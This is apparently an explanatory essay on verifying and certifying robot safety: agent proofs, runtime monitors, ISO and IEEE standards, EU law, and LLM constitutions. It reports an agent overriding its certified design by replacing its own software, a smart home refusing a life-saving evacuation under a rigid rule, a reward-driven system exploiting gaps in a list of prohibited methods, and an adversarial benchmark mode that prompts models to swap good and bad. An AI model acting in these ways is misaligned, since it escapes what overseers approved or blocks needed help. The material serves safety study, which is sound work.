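A loose cable prevents the robot from carrying out a choice, but the agent can also fail to make the choice because it lacks the belief that should have prompted it. The inspection robot's agent learns about obstacles only from a laser scanner, and another program first flattens the scanner's three-dimensional picture into a two-dimensional scan. If a pipe juts into the robot's path above the heights that the scan includes, the agent never believes the robot is too close, so the plan which that belief should trigger never runs.

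Even with a good sensor, stopping in time depends on the threshold. The printed code creates the belief that the robot is too close when the smallest laser reading falls below 5 centimetres, but the laser measures distance from the scanner, not from the front of the robot. If the scanner sat 20 centimetres behind the front edge and no other code corrected for this, the robot would hit a wall before its agent formed the belief. The robot stopped in every laboratory test, so the team presumably allowed for the offset. Five centimetres also leaves very little room to stop, because a robot moving at half a metre per second covers it in a tenth of a second. In that time the order has to reach the motors and the wheels have to stop.

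An agent can choose only among the options it receives. The 2019 governor could compare only walks to different points. If a shouted warning would have stopped the person sooner, the governor could not have chosen it, and the proof that it picks the best available task would still have held. Likewise, the tea robot might take the less dangerous of two routes past an unsteady resident because nobody had given the planner the option of waiting.

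Finally, the rules themselves can be wrong. Benjumea and colleagues point out that stopping does not guarantee safety, since the robot might stop next to a hazard. The smart home that would not evacuate at night is a clearer case, because its program applied an established ethical principle exactly as written.

### The smart home, step by step

Dennis and Fisher print a simplified version of the home's model. The home can turn on the lights, attempt an evacuation, do both or do neither. It predicts the results from a few causal rules:

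- The lights are on if the home turns them on.
- People can see if the lights are on or it is daylight.
- People leave if the home attempts an evacuation and they can see.
- People are safe if they leave or if there is no danger in the house, and a fire is a danger.

If a fire breaks out at night, and we count only −1 for the resources the lights use and +10 for people's safety, the four options compare as follows.

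| What the home does | Result | Total utility |
|---|---|---|
| Neither | People stay in the burning house | 0 |
| Turns on the lights | People can see but stay | −1 |
| Attempts an evacuation | People cannot see, so they stay | 0 |
| Both | People leave and are safe | −1 + 10 = 9 |

The program then applies the principle of double effect, which it treats as five conditions:

1. The action itself is not bad.
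2. None of its intended consequences is bad.
3. At least one intended consequence is good.
4. No bad consequence is the means to a good one.
5. The total utility is positive.

Doing both is the only option that meets the fifth condition. To check the fourth, the program tests what causes what by removing one consequence from the model and checking what else changes. Without the lights, people cannot see, so they do not leave and are not safe. Having the lights on is therefore a means to their safety, but it also counts as bad because its utility is negative. The principle therefore forbids the only option that would save anyone.

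Better estimates of the utilities would not have helped. The fourth condition depends only on whether a utility is positive or negative, so the home would still refuse if the lights had a utility of -0.001 and safety had a utility of a million.

Dennis and Fisher admit they had not fully understood the conditions when they built the model. The team could not agree on a fix, which is partly why the case remained unpublished until 2024. They now lean towards treating resource consumption as a separate consequence of having the lights on. If the program removes only the consumption, people can still see and leave, so the consumption is not a means to their safety.

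This repair satisfies the fourth condition, but it may not be enough. In the printed model, leaving the house is the intended consequence of an evacuation and has no utility. Unless the designers give leaving a positive utility or also list safety as an intended consequence, the repaired home would fail the third condition and still not evacuate. After any repair, the designers would have to rerun the scenario checks.

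### Jilk's inner agent

In the paper that contains his theorem about general checkers, Jilk also objects to proofs about a robot's decision-making part. He calls the robot's whole computing system the *outer agent*. It begins where sensor signals become data and ends where data goes out to the motors. A component inside it may itself count as an agent, which Jilk calls an "agentic homunculus". He then constructs a useless one:

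1. The inner agent receives some input and can produce only two outputs. G means that it will choose a good action, and B means that it will choose a bad one.
2. Its specification requires it always to output G.
3. The developers program it to output G whatever the input, so the proof is easy.
4. The output influences the rest of the robot in some way that nobody specifies.

The developers have now built an agent with "provably good intentions". Inside the tea robot, this agent could output G while the arm poured tea into a resident's lap. The proof has no value because everything that matters happens outside the agent.

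At the other extreme, developers could try to prove that the outer agent behaves well. They would need rules for sequences of sensor data and motor commands. Writing those rules would require working out which combinations of movements lead to harm, and that takes a model of the physical world and of how people react. Jilk thinks no such model is complete enough to guarantee good outcomes.

He places the approach of Fisher, Dennis and Webster between these extremes. He accepts that their proofs are not empty, but thinks they become feasible "by leaving out the hard part". He compares this to Moravec's paradox, the observation that abstract reasoning is easier to program than the perception and movement that people do effortlessly.

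Jilk's main example is a system with the rule "never kill a human". He assumes it can reliably tell humans from everything else, but it still needs a definition of "kill". If the designers list methods of killing and the instruments for each, such as weapons and poisons, the list will never be complete, and a system that gains reward from killing someone will find a method that is not on it. The designers could instead forbid the system to *cause* a human's death, but then they have to define "cause" and decide how much responsibility or risk counts. Jilk adds that an agent might change its intentions while carrying them out.

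### Correct choices and accurate beliefs

*Verifying autonomous systems* (Fisher, Dennis and Webster, 2013), published three years before Jilk's paper, replaced the question of whether a system is correct with two separate analyses. The first determines whether the system makes only correct choices, given what it believes. The second assesses how accurate and reliable those beliefs are, and may need quite different techniques because the world is continuous and uncertain. Fisher, Dennis and Webster carried out only the first analysis, and stated that their guarantees were about decisions, not overall effects.

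This answers part of the objection. In his abstract, Jilk criticises layered designs for mistakenly equating intentions with actions or outcomes, which is unfair to an article that separates them explicitly. The distinction also explains why a good proof about an agent differs from his useless one. The signal G refers to nothing an examiner could measure, but an examiner can check the tea robot's belief that a cup is hot by putting a thermometer in a hundred cups and counting how often the belief is right.

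Even if the robot's choices are correct and its beliefs are accurate, its arm can still drop the cup. The layered design assigns that risk to the tests of control and hardware, but neither analysis covers a harm that the designers left off their list. Suppose the designers of the tea robot listed only collisions and scalds. The robot could correctly believe that a biscuit contains nuts and that a resident is allergic to them, and still give her the biscuit. Jilk's example about killing shows the same problem, and Fisher, Dennis and Webster's distinction does not solve it.

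His example is also harsher than the usual case because his system is rewarded for killing and can invent new methods. An agent that only follows plans written by its programmers does not look for gaps in a list of laws, and a reviewer can read every plan. The danger grows if a separate planner or a learned controller gives the agent new plans.

Jilk objects to the language of certainty in discussions of *general* artificial intelligence, which would have to work in any environment. He grants that limited, abstract verification can be useful for systems "operating in a narrow and regulated domain". A care-home corridor with a speed limit is arguably such a domain. His argument therefore gives a body certifying the tea robot good reason to limit what the certificate claims, but little reason to refuse the proof as evidence.

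### Joining the proof to sensors and motors

Engineers usually connect a proof about an agent to the world by writing down what the proof assumes about everything else. In *Engineering Reliable Autonomous Systems*, Farrell, Luckcuck and colleagues (2026) describe this as the assumption/guarantee style, in which a component guarantees some properties on the assumption that others hold. Engineers can then establish each assumption by whatever method suits it.

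The satellite in *Verifying autonomous systems* shows how the parts fit together. With A for "the agent carries out an action", and one link added between intention and action, the argument is:

- Sensors: □(¬on_path → ◇B ¬on_path)
- Agent's choice: □(B ¬on_path → ◇I on_path)
- Agent's action: □(I on_path → ◇A go_to_path)
- Control and thrusters: □(A go_to_path → ◇on_path)

Together these give

□(¬on_path → ◇on_path)

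The conclusion is that whenever the satellite is off its path, it eventually gets back. This contains no B, so it is about the satellite itself. Model checking can establish the two lines about the agent, but engineers have to test the sensors and analyse the path planning and the thrusters.

The same method works for beliefs that depend on another machine. For the robot that lifts rubble, the group proved that if its intention to free the survivor always leads it eventually to believe the rubble is clear, then a message giving the survivor's location eventually leads it to believe she is free. For the two robots to work as a team, the radio link between them must also be reliable, which is another assumption to check.

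No test can show that a real sensor always works, so in practice the assumptions about hardware become failure rates. Suppose examiners find that the tea robot's camera misses a walking frame in at most 1 encounter in 1,000, and that the robot fails to stop in time after the order in at most 1 in 2,000. The proof can't reduce the camera's errors, but if it shows that the agent adds none between the camera's detection and the order to stop, the robot fails to stop in time in at most 3 encounters in 2,000, even if the two faults tend to occur together.

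There can be components between the agent's choice and the robot's movement that are easy to overlook. On the inspection robot, a small program between the agent and the wheels decides whether to pass on the navigation system's speed commands. Benjumea and colleagues proved that it outputs zero speed if the agent has requested a stop, and otherwise passes each command on unchanged. Their proof covers a model written in the verification language Dafny, but the robot runs a Python program, so somebody still has to check that the two match.

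The inspection robot also shows how parts that look separate can fail together. The safety agent is supposed to oversee the navigation system, but both use the same laser scanner and computer. If the scanner misses the pipe, the navigation system may drive the robot towards it and the agent will not intervene. The team says a final version should have separate processors and sensors.

Farrell and colleagues describe a robotic arm for capturing space debris, for which engineers wrote 20 requirements on matters such as choosing a grasping point and limiting force. They combined proofs, simulation and tests on a physical rig. The physical tests showed that the hardware could not meet some requirements that had seemed satisfactory in simulation.

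In another of the report's cases, a robot must check a person's gaze, hand position and grip before handing them a table leg. The researchers used model checking, simulation and physical experiments, and corrected the models or requirements of each using results from the others. Even so, Farrell and colleagues regard the assurance of autonomous systems as unresolved.

### Monitoring the assumptions

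An assumption that held in the laboratory can fail in use. A runtime monitor can check for this while the robot operates, if the robot has the data needed to test the assumption. In the debris project, engineers deliberately added faults, and the monitors detected them.

A monitor can also block an action. Paltrinieri and Ferrando (2026), in *ROSMonitoring in Action*, tested this on a simulated wheeled robot with an arm and a gripper. One software package drove the robot and another planned the arm's movements, and neither knew enough about what the other was doing. The monitor enforced three rules:

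- The robot may start driving only if the arm is folded or in its carrying position.
- The arm may not start a new movement while the robot is driving.
- The gripper may not open while the robot is driving.

In one scenario, the robot picked up a box and set off on a five-metre drive. After two metres, it received a request to open the gripper. The robot dropped the box when it ran without the monitor, but kept the gripper closed and drove on when the monitor was running. In a second scenario, the monitor refused an arm movement in the same way. The researchers did not test whether the monitor would refuse to let the robot start driving with its arm extended.

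The monitor can reject a request before the robot's control software accepts it. After that, the monitor has to send a cancel order to stop the action. If it only blocks the progress reports, the action continues and the program that requested it no longer receives updates.

Monitoring also takes time. In a separate benchmark of very short computing tasks, it made runs about 6.5 times slower at the median. When one pair of programs exchanged requests, it added about 5 to 8 milliseconds per task, which hardly matters for a drive that takes several seconds but could matter for rapid corrections to an arm. The benchmark's checker approved everything without evaluating any rule, so a checker that does evaluate rules may take longer.

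The monitor checks requests using what the software reports. If the box slips because the gripper is worn, the monitor has no request to reject. A monitor for the tea robot could detect that the camera has stopped sending pictures, but not that a resident is sitting behind a trolley, hidden from every sensor.

### Checking the certificate in operation

After certification, a robot wears out and its surroundings change. In *Verifiable Self-Certifying Autonomous Systems*, Fisher, Collins and colleagues proposed in 2018 that the robot should check for itself whether it is still within the limits of its certification. It only detects that it is leaving those limits, or is about to, and tries to keep the problem from getting worse. The term "self-certifying" is a little misleading, because the robot doesn't issue itself a new certificate.

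The design gives the robot a *safety model*, which contains the limits and assumptions from the original certification, and a *self model*, which describes how each of its parts should behave. For example, a sensor's expected rate in the self model might be 20 readings a second. If the actual rate drops to 10, the agent can conclude that the sensor is faulty and use another. A sensor that sends wrong readings at the expected rate is often harder to notice.

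The paper's main example is an unmanned aircraft that must send its status to the ground at least once a second. The aircraft's self model defines the antenna as working if and only if the aircraft can both send and receive. When the antenna is damaged, a monitor infers that the aircraft can't send and warns the agent that the aircraft has broken the requirement. The agent can then look for another way to communicate or, in the worst case, make an emergency landing.

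The monitor's conclusion does not follow from the definition. A faulty antenna means that the aircraft can't send *or* can't receive, so it may still be able to report its status. The example allows for this later, when the agent assesses the damage. Such a false alarm is better than a missed fault, but it could cause an unnecessary emergency landing, so the monitors need verification too. Fisher and colleagues expected engineers to write the first monitors by hand, because extracting them automatically from long safety documents would be very difficult. They presented a design and left deployment to future work.

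Robots that learn create a further problem because their reasoning can change as well as their hardware. In *Ensuring Trustworthy and Ethical Behaviour in Intelligent Logical Agents*, Costantini (2020) argues that checks before deployment are not enough for such agents. She proposes that they regularly check conditions chosen by their designers and take countermeasures if one fails, possibly by replacing part of their own software. An agent could even refuse to follow behaviour from its original design if it conflicts with rules the agent has learned. This might prevent harm in a situation the designers had not foreseen, but the agent would no longer be behaving as the certifying body had approved.

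Dennis and Fisher suggest a check for systems that learn their users' values and store them as explicit rules. Whenever the rules change, the system could rerun a set of standard scenarios and report any result that conflicts with standard ethics. If a smart home learned that its owner hates having the lights on after midnight, it would have to rerun the scenario of a fire at night before acting on the new preference.

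## What existing robot standards certify

If the tea robot's manufacturer applied for a certificate today, the certifying body would look for a published standard to assess the robot against. There are a great many, but Fisher and colleagues observed in 2020 that many of them are not used by any regulator and that most contain little or nothing on autonomy. The most exact standards concern physical safety, such as how reliably a robot must stop when a person comes near.

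### Factory robots, service robots and robots that balance

ISO 10218 is the main safety standard for industrial robots, and ISO published new editions of both parts in February 2025. ISO's *Robotics — Safety requirements — Part 1* (2025) covers the robot alone, which it treats as "partly completed machinery". ISO's *Robotics — Safety requirements — Part 2* (2025) covers the finished application, including the tool at the end of the arm, the workpiece and the task program.

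Manufacturers advertise "collaborative robots" that can work beside people without a fence. Part 1 doesn't use this term, because engineers can validate only an application as collaborative. The same arm may be harmless with a sponge and lethal with a knife, so certifying the arm alone can't establish that people are safe next to it.

In *Warning! Explicit Content*, Nelson Shea (2025) counts more than 20 required safety functions in the new Part 1, compared with just a few in the 2011 edition. She works for a robot manufacturer and has chaired an ISO working group on robot safety. She says every manufacturer has gaps to close before ISO withdraws the old edition, probably in spring 2027.

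Neither part covers the tea robot. Part 2 excludes healthcare, service robots that the public can approach, and the hazards of a mobile platform driving around with an arm on it. The relevant standard is ISO 13482, whose 2014 edition covers personal care robots. Its replacement, *Robotics — Safety requirements for service robots*, also covers commercial use and sets conditions for physical contact with people. The final draft reached the approval stage on 24 July 2025 and was still there in June 2026. Until ISO publishes it, a certificate for the tea robot would have to refer to the 2014 edition.

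Robots that must balance actively have no ISO safety standard of their own yet. Many machines become safe when someone cuts the power, but a two-legged robot falls over, possibly onto the person it stopped to protect. ISO noted in its proposal for a new standard that such machines were already in use. The resulting document, ISO 25785-1, *Robotics — Safety requirements for dynamically stable industrial mobile robots*, was a committee draft in June 2026. It applies only in workplaces that exclude or restrict the public, and it refers to ISO 13482 for robots used elsewhere. ISO also has a working draft of requirements common to service and industrial robots.

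### From a hazard to a performance level

Suppose the tea robot weighs 60 kilograms and could knock a resident over. Its designers must first try to remove the hazard, for example by making the robot lighter or slower. If that isn't enough, they add protective measures, and they may use warnings only for the risk that remains. A fence is impractical in a corridor, so they choose a *safety function* that stops the robot when a person comes near. ISO 10218-1 has a similar function for factory robots, called speed and separation monitoring.

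ISO 13849-1, a general standard for the safety-related parts of machine controls, sets out how reliable such a function has to be. IFA (2017), the occupational safety institute of Germany's statutory accident insurers, explains the method in a handbook. The designers answer three questions, on the assumption that the safety function does not exist yet:

- **How severe is the injury?** A broken hip counts as serious, because it often leaves permanent damage.
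- **How often are people exposed?** If it happens more than once every 15 minutes, exposure is frequent. In a busy corridor it is.
- **Can people avoid the harm?** A fit adult can step out of the way of a slow robot, but a resident with a walking frame probably can't.

The answers lead through a branching diagram to one of five performance levels. Serious injury, frequent exposure and little chance of avoiding the hazard give level e, the strictest. If the designers judged instead that residents could step aside, the level would be d.

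| Performance level | Dangerous failures per hour | At the upper limit, one failure in |
|---|---|---|
| a | 10⁻⁵ to 10⁻⁴ | 10,000 hours |
| b | 3 × 10⁻⁶ to 10⁻⁵ | 100,000 hours |
| c | 10⁻⁶ to 3 × 10⁻⁶ | 333,000 hours |
| d | 10⁻⁷ to 10⁻⁶ | 1 million hours |
| e | 10⁻⁸ to 10⁻⁷ | 10 million hours |

These figures come from the handbook, which follows the 2015 edition of the standard. *Fourth edition of EN ISO 13849-1* (2023), a guide from DGUV, the insurers' umbrella organisation, reports that the standard's 2023 edition renames the failure rate without changing it technically.

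If 1,000 tea robots each work 12 hours a day, they run for about 4.4 million hours a year. At level d, up to four or five of them could lose the stopping function each year, compared with at most about one every two years at level e. A robot that has lost the function can hit someone only if that person is in its way before the staff notice the fault. The choice between the two levels, which differ by a factor of ten, depends entirely on whether the designers think a resident can step aside.

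The designers may lower the result by one level if a hazardous event is improbable, for instance because comparable machines have had few accidents. IFA warns them not to go below the level of those machines. A good accident record doesn't show that the machines were safer than they needed to be.

### Writing the function down

The 2023 edition requires a precise description of each safety function. DGUV lists 13 entries for it, and eight of them might look like this for the tea robot:

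| Entry | Tea robot |
|---|---|
| Trigger | A person comes within 1.5 metres in the direction of travel |
| Reaction | Both wheels brake to a standstill |
| Required performance level | e |
| Response time | At most 0.7 seconds |
| Operating modes | All, including when staff steer the robot by hand |
| Priority | Ahead of the function that makes the robot clear a fire door |
| Loss of power | Springs apply the brakes |
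| Restart | When the area has been clear for two seconds |

This specification is far more exact than "a robot may not injure a human being". It contains a threshold, a deadline and a rule for conflicts, which engineers have to add when they formalise a law. They can specify these here because the function concerns one movement and one kind of danger.

The numbers still depend on how fast people are assumed to walk. Designers of machine safeguards commonly assume 1.6 metres per second. A robot travelling at 0.5 metres per second that takes 0.2 seconds to react and then brakes evenly for half a second covers 0.23 metres before it stops. In those 0.7 seconds, a resident walking towards it at the assumed speed covers 1.12 metres. Together they cover 1.35 metres, so a trigger distance of 1.5 metres leaves 15 centimetres for measurement errors. A grandchild running at 3 metres per second covers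 2.1 metres in the same time and would reach the robot before it stopped, even though nothing had failed.

The designers find the level that the function achieves by adding up the failure rates of all the parts it needs. Suppose these are 3 × 10⁻⁸ per hour for the sensors, 1 × 10⁻⁸ for the controller and 2 × 10⁻⁸ for each of the two wheel drives. The sum is 8 × 10⁻⁸, which is within level e. If the robot also freezes its arm and the arm's drive adds 3 × 10⁻⁸, the sum rises to 1.1 × 10⁻⁷ and the function drops to level d.

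IFA describes the same problem for a machine with five drives behind a guard door, and recommends counting only the movements that endanger a person at that spot. The tea robot's designers would therefore leave its arm out of this safety function if the arm could not hurt anyone there, although the robot could still freeze it. That is legitimate, but a reader of the certificate needs to know what "stop" covers.

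The standard requires more than a low failure rate. For the higher levels, designers often build two channels so that one fault cannot disable the function. They must also guard against a single cause, such as dirt or overheating, that could disable both channels. The standard scores these safeguards, and a design needs at least 65 of 100 points. The nuclear inspection robot shows why this check is useful, because its navigation system and safety agent shared a scanner and a computer.

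### Testing it

Once the calculated level is high enough, the designers validate the function by analysis and testing. They could push a dummy into the robot's path at walking speed and measure how long the robot takes to stop. They could also unplug a sensor, cut the power and short-circuit a wire, checking each time that the robot stops. For industrial robots, an annex to ISO 10218-1 specifies how to measure stopping times and distances.

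They can't confirm the failure rate by watching the robot. A limit of 10⁻⁷ per hour would take 30 million hours without a dangerous failure to confirm, or about 3,400 years for one robot, by the same reasoning that gave 3,000 clean trials for a limit of 1 in 1,000. The performance level is therefore calculated from the reliability of the parts, supported by tests of how the function reacts to faults. This works reasonably well for relays and brakes, because manufacturers have long records of how they wear out.

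The failure rate covers random faults in components. It doesn't include cases where sensors that scan at knee height miss a resident lying on the floor, because no component has failed. It also excludes mistakes in the specification or the software, which don't arise at a steady rate. The standard deals with these mistakes through rules for development, review and testing, and IFA stresses that even an excellent failure rate is worthless if the designers have neglected those rules. According to DGUV, the software section of the 2023 edition contains no specific requirements for artificial intelligence.

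A certificate for this function would be narrow, but it would cover the robot's movements rather than its reasoning. It would hold even if the agent had just decided to drive into somebody, provided that the brakes override the agent. The function would not stop the agent from handing a scalding cup to a resident with shaky hands, because the wheels are already stopped.

### Standards for ethics

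Ethics standards cover harms of that kind and others that no brake can prevent, such as a lonely resident coming to believe that the robot is fond of her. The standards differ in what an assessor would examine.

| Document | What it contains | What an assessor would examine |
|---|---|---|
| BS 8611 | A list of ethical hazards and a method for assessing the risks | Nothing formally, since it is guidance |
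| IEEE 7000 | A process for building values into a design | The organisation's work on a project |
| IEEE 7001 | Graded levels of transparency | The product and its documentation |
| IEEE CertifAIEd | A certification scheme with ethical criteria | The product or service, and how its owner manages it |

The British Standards Institution (BSI) first published BS 8611 in 2016 and revised it in 2023. It covers hazards such as deception, loss of privacy and over-reliance on a robot. Designers estimate the risk of each hazard and look for ways to reduce it, much as they do with physical hazards. For a lonely resident, they might give the robot a plainer voice and have the staff explain what it is. But BS 8611 is a guide, and nobody can formally claim to comply with BSI's guides. A manufacturer can say that it used BS 8611, but not that its robot is certified to it.

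IEEE 7000, published in 2021 by the engineers' association IEEE, describes how a project team should find out what matters to the people affected, rank these values and turn them into design requirements. An assessor can check whether the team consulted those people and whether each requirement traces back to a value. The standard does not specify how the robot should behave. One care home might rank privacy first and another safety, and their robots could behave in opposite ways when a resident falls while undressed, even though both teams followed the process.

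IEEE 7001, also from 2021, comes closer to a product standard. It sets levels of transparency from 0 to 5 for several groups, including users, safety certifiers and accident investigators. For users, level 1 requires information about how the system works. Level 3 requires the robot to explain immediately, when asked, why it has just done something, and level 4 requires it to explain what it would do in a given situation. An assessor can test this by asking the tea robot a few questions. A robot that would leave a fallen resident on the floor could still reach level 4 if it explained this accurately, because the level concerns only the explanation.

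IEEE CertifAIEd is a certification scheme in which assessors examine a system against criteria for transparency, accountability, algorithmic bias and privacy, and successful applicants receive a mark. IEEE also certifies people under the same name, so a professional's CertifAIEd credential doesn't show that any product has passed. The criteria would help establish who sees the tea robot's recordings and who answers complaints, but they don't include behavioural laws like Asimov's.

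A short moral code for robotics does exist in Britain, although it isn't a standard and has no legal force. In 2010 the Engineering and Physical Sciences Research Council (EPSRC), a public funding body, brought together a group that included roboticists, lawyers and social scientists to write alternatives to Asimov's laws. Their *Principles of Robotics* are, in paraphrase:

1. Nobody should design robots solely or mainly to kill or harm people, except in the interests of national security.
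2. People, not robots, are responsible. They should design and operate robots to comply with existing law and fundamental rights, including privacy, as far as practicable.
3. Robots are products, and their designers should use processes that assure their safety and security.
4. Designers should not use a robot's appearance to deceive vulnerable users, and its machine nature should be transparent.
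5. It should be possible to find out who is legally responsible for a robot.

All five principles are duties of people, unlike Asimov's laws, which are orders to a robot. Charisi and colleagues justify putting the duty on people by arguing that a person may have her own motives to behave well, but a robot's motivation comes from its designers, users and regulators. An assessor could check some of the principles, for example by looking for the name of the responsible person on the tea robot, but she would be checking how people had designed and labelled it. The robot itself would not need any moral rules to pass.

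### Safe distances in traffic

*On a Formal Model of Safe and Scalable Self-driving Cars* (2017), by Shalev-Shwartz, Shammah and Shashua of Mobileye, proposes *responsibility-sensitive safety*, a model that gives an automated car a small set of rules for its own conduct. The model aims to ensure that the car never causes a collision, though the car may still be involved in one. Unlike the approval rules for automated cars, it does not require the car to obey all traffic law.

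The best-known rule concerns the distance to the car in front. The rear car must keep at least

*d* = *vt* + ½*at*² + (*v* + *at*)² / (2*b*) − *u*² / (2*B*)

or zero if the result is negative. Here *v* is the speed of the rear car and *u* that of the front car. The rear car takes *t* seconds to respond, and the formula allows for the possibility that it accelerates at a rate *a* until then. It then brakes at a rate of at least *b*, while the front car brakes at a rate of at most *B*.

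Suppose both cars travel at 30 m/s. The rear car takes half a second to respond and may accelerate at up to 2 m/s² during that time. It then brakes at 8 m/s², and the front car brakes at 10 m/s².

*d* = 15 + 0.25 + 31² / 16 − 30² / 20 ≈ 30.3 metres

The motorway rule gave 26.25 metres for the same speeds, response time and braking rates. The extra 4 metres are there because the rear car may still be speeding up when the front car starts to brake.

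The first three terms describe the rear car, so its manufacturer can measure or control them, at least on a dry road with good tyres. The last term is a guess about the front car's brakes. If the front car brakes at 12 m/s² instead of 10, it stops in 37.5 metres rather than 45. In the worst case, the rear car would then need 7.5 metres more than it has and would hit the front car. If the front car hits a stationary lorry and stops almost at once, the rear car would need about 75 metres.

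The rear car has followed the rule in both cases, and according to the model it is not to blame. It resembles the "innocent" robot of Fisher, Dennis and Webster, which causes an accident because its beliefs are wrong. A cautious manufacturer could assume much harder braking, but the car would then have to leave a larger gap, and on a busy motorway other drivers would keep moving into it.

IEEE 2846, a standard from 2022, covers these assumptions. It specifies which kinds of foreseeable behaviour by other road users a safety model for automated driving must take into account, such as how hard the vehicle ahead may brake, but it does not set the numbers. A manufacturer can therefore follow IEEE 2846 with a gap of 30 metres or 75, and a buyer could not tell which from a certificate that named only the standard. The certificate would also have to include the values of *a*, *b*, *B* and *t*.

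### What EU law will require

Some of these standards are *harmonised*, which means the EU has listed them in its Official Journal as a way to show compliance with European product law. If a manufacturer follows one, its machine is presumed to meet the corresponding legal requirements. In many cases, the manufacturer assesses the machine itself and no outside body issues a certificate.

The Machinery Regulation (EU) 2023/1230 replaces the Machinery Directive, and most of its articles apply from 20 January 2027, according to IFA's 2025 handbook. Before selling a safety component with wholly or partly *self-evolving* behaviour based on machine learning, a manufacturer must involve a notified body, an independent organisation that a member state has designated to assess products. The same requirement applies to vehicle lifts. For all these products, the Regulation adds the option of having the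 notified body examine a single unit.

The list does not include every robot that uses machine learning. If the tea robot's brakes depend on a system that learns to recognise people and keeps adjusting while it works, the notified body has to be involved. Learning which residents like to chat does not require this, because it has nothing to do with a safety function. Under the Regulation, software alone can now also count as a safety component if it performs a safety function and its maker sells it separately.

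Several of the requirements in Annex III of the Regulation concern decisions. A machine with self-evolving behaviour must not act beyond its defined task and movement space and, where relevant, must be able to tell its operators what it is about to do and why. Software-based safety systems must allow data about their safety-related decisions to be recorded, and the manufacturer or user must keep that data for a year.

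These rules would help an investigator work out why the tea robot failed to brake for somebody, but they do not prescribe how it should weigh one person's safety against another's order. ISO 13849-1 has no specific requirements for artificial intelligence, so a notified body cannot simply take from it a test for a person detector built with machine learning.

The EU's AI Act adds duties for high-risk systems, such as risk management and human oversight, but the EU has postponed them. According to the National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026), they will now apply from 2 December 2027 to uses that the Act lists individually, such as recruitment, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in products that already fall under EU safety law. A robot maker will therefore have to satisfy the Machinery Regulation about a year and a half before any of the AI Act's product duties begin.

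### Moral codes and robot reasoning

None of these standards, schemes or laws certifies that a robot conforms to a general moral code. CertifAIEd's ethical criteria concern matters such as bias and privacy, and IEEE 7000 leaves the choice of values to each project.

None of these standards certifies a property of a robot's reasoning either, such as never choosing an action it believes will harm a person. The closest provisions are the transparency levels in IEEE 7001 and the record-keeping duty in the Machinery Regulation, which make reasons visible without restricting them. Fisher and colleagues found in 2020 that nobody could yet turn written standards into formal specifications that a verification tool could check.

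A manufacturer could still try to use a proof about its agent as part of the evidence for a safety function. But ISO 13849-1 requires the description of a safety function to state the permitted response time. The proof about the nuclear inspection robot's agent, for example, includes no deadline for stopping, so the assessor would also need measurements of the robot's response time.

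## Robots run by learned models

Many newer robots choose their actions with learned models, which lack the explicit beliefs and readable plans of a BDI agent. A learned model is a neural network, a very large set of simple arithmetic units whose settings are learned from examples rather than set by a programmer. If one ran the tea robot, an assessor could read every file without finding a line that states what the robot does when a resident is in its way.

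A *language model* can plan for a robot by writing out the steps of a task. A *vision-language-action model* turns camera images and an instruction directly into motor commands. *Gemini Robotics 2 brings whole body intelligence to robots* (Parada, 2026) describes a Google DeepMind system in which a planning model, Gemini Robotics ER 2, observes the room, talks to people and works out the steps, while an action model moves the robot's body.

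Some pattern in the planner's numbers may correspond to "the east corridor is dangerous", but it has no label, and no explicit rule connects it to a choice. The formula □(B harmful(east_corridor) → ¬I use(east_corridor)) therefore refers to nothing in this robot. A catalogue claim is easier to apply here because it concerns conduct, which examiners can test in any robot.

### Constitutions in plain English

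Roboticists said in 2009 that they could not program Asimov's laws because the laws are in English. A language model accepts English, so a manufacturer can now simply put the laws in front of every request. Researchers call such a text a *constitution*. Sermanet, Majumdar and colleagues (2025), in *Generating Robot Constitutions & Benchmarks for Semantic Safety*, had models at Google DeepMind write constitutions from pictures of everyday scenes:

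1. The team took a still from a video of a robot or a person at work in a home or office.
2. A model suggested a dangerous addition, such as a small child or a chainsaw, and an image generator added it.
3. The model invented good and bad instructions for the new scene, along with rules against the bad ones. One rule was "I shall never point a running chainsaw at any living being".
4. A merging program went through thousands of such rules and kept a rule only if it added something new and caused no ethical conflict.
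5. For some constitutions, a model then looked for a situation in which a rule gave a bad result, amended the rule, and repeated this up to ten times.

An amendment to Asimov's First Law illustrates the last step. A robot that may not injure a human being might refuse to perform life-saving surgery, so the amended law requires it to minimise harm instead. Broad exceptions of this kind make traffic rules hard to check.

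The team tested the constitutions on its ASIMOV benchmark, whose questions are based on the altered pictures, American hospital injury reports and ethical dilemmas. Each question describes a situation and an instruction, but no robot moves during the test. The model answers whether the instruction is undesirable or, if it has been given a constitution, whether the instruction violates it. The score is the share of answers that agree with human judgements.

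The team also ran the questions in an adversarial mode, prompting the model to swap good and bad but still follow its constitution. The model in every row is Gemini 1.5 Pro.

| Constitution | Normal | Adversarial | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 83.6% | 33.6% | 58.6% |
| Asimov's three laws | 85.1% | 65.1% | 75.1% |
| Asimov's three laws, amended ten times | 81.5% | 54.0% | 67.7% |
| Generated constitution with the best average | 87.7% | 80.9% | 84.3% |

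The rise from 58.6% to 84.3% comes mostly from the adversarial mode, where a model without a constitution scores badly if it follows the order to swap good and bad. In normal use the gain is only about four percentage points, and even that comparison is imperfect because the model answered a different question in each case. Sermanet and colleagues acknowledge that the question used without a constitution is more ambiguous and puts the model at a disadvantage.

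The constitution with the best average score has 128 rules and almost 300,000 characters, or roughly 50,000 words. Care home staff would probably not read it before agreeing to it. A two-line text about what a good person would do, amended once, scored slightly higher in normal mode (88.8%) but only 61.3% in adversarial mode, because it relies on the model's own judgement of what is good.

The same constitution can affect two models differently. On the injury questions, Asimov's laws lowered Gemini's score from 89.7% to 87.6% and raised GPT-4 Turbo's from 90.6% to 92.0%. A certifying body would therefore have to assess a constitution together with the exact model that uses it.

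### Why an average score is not conformance

At 87.7% agreement, about one answer in eight differs from the human judgement. Conformance allows no such exceptions, and even a much higher average would not establish it. If one question in 200 concerned hot drinks, a model could get all of those wrong and still score 99.5%.

The score also gives equal weight to wrongly rejecting an instruction and wrongly approving one, though wrongly approving one can do more harm. In a live demonstration, the model objected to cutting a banana because its constitution included a rule against damaging fragile items. That error is minor, but wrongly approving an instruction could injure a resident's skin. The developer may also train a model on questions like those in the test. *Gemini Robotics* (2025), Google DeepMind's first report on the system, says the company did this with ASIMOV data, and it found little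 difference on these questions between the specially trained model and the general one. Sermanet and colleagues say that their constitutions are for research and not for uses that need safety guarantees.

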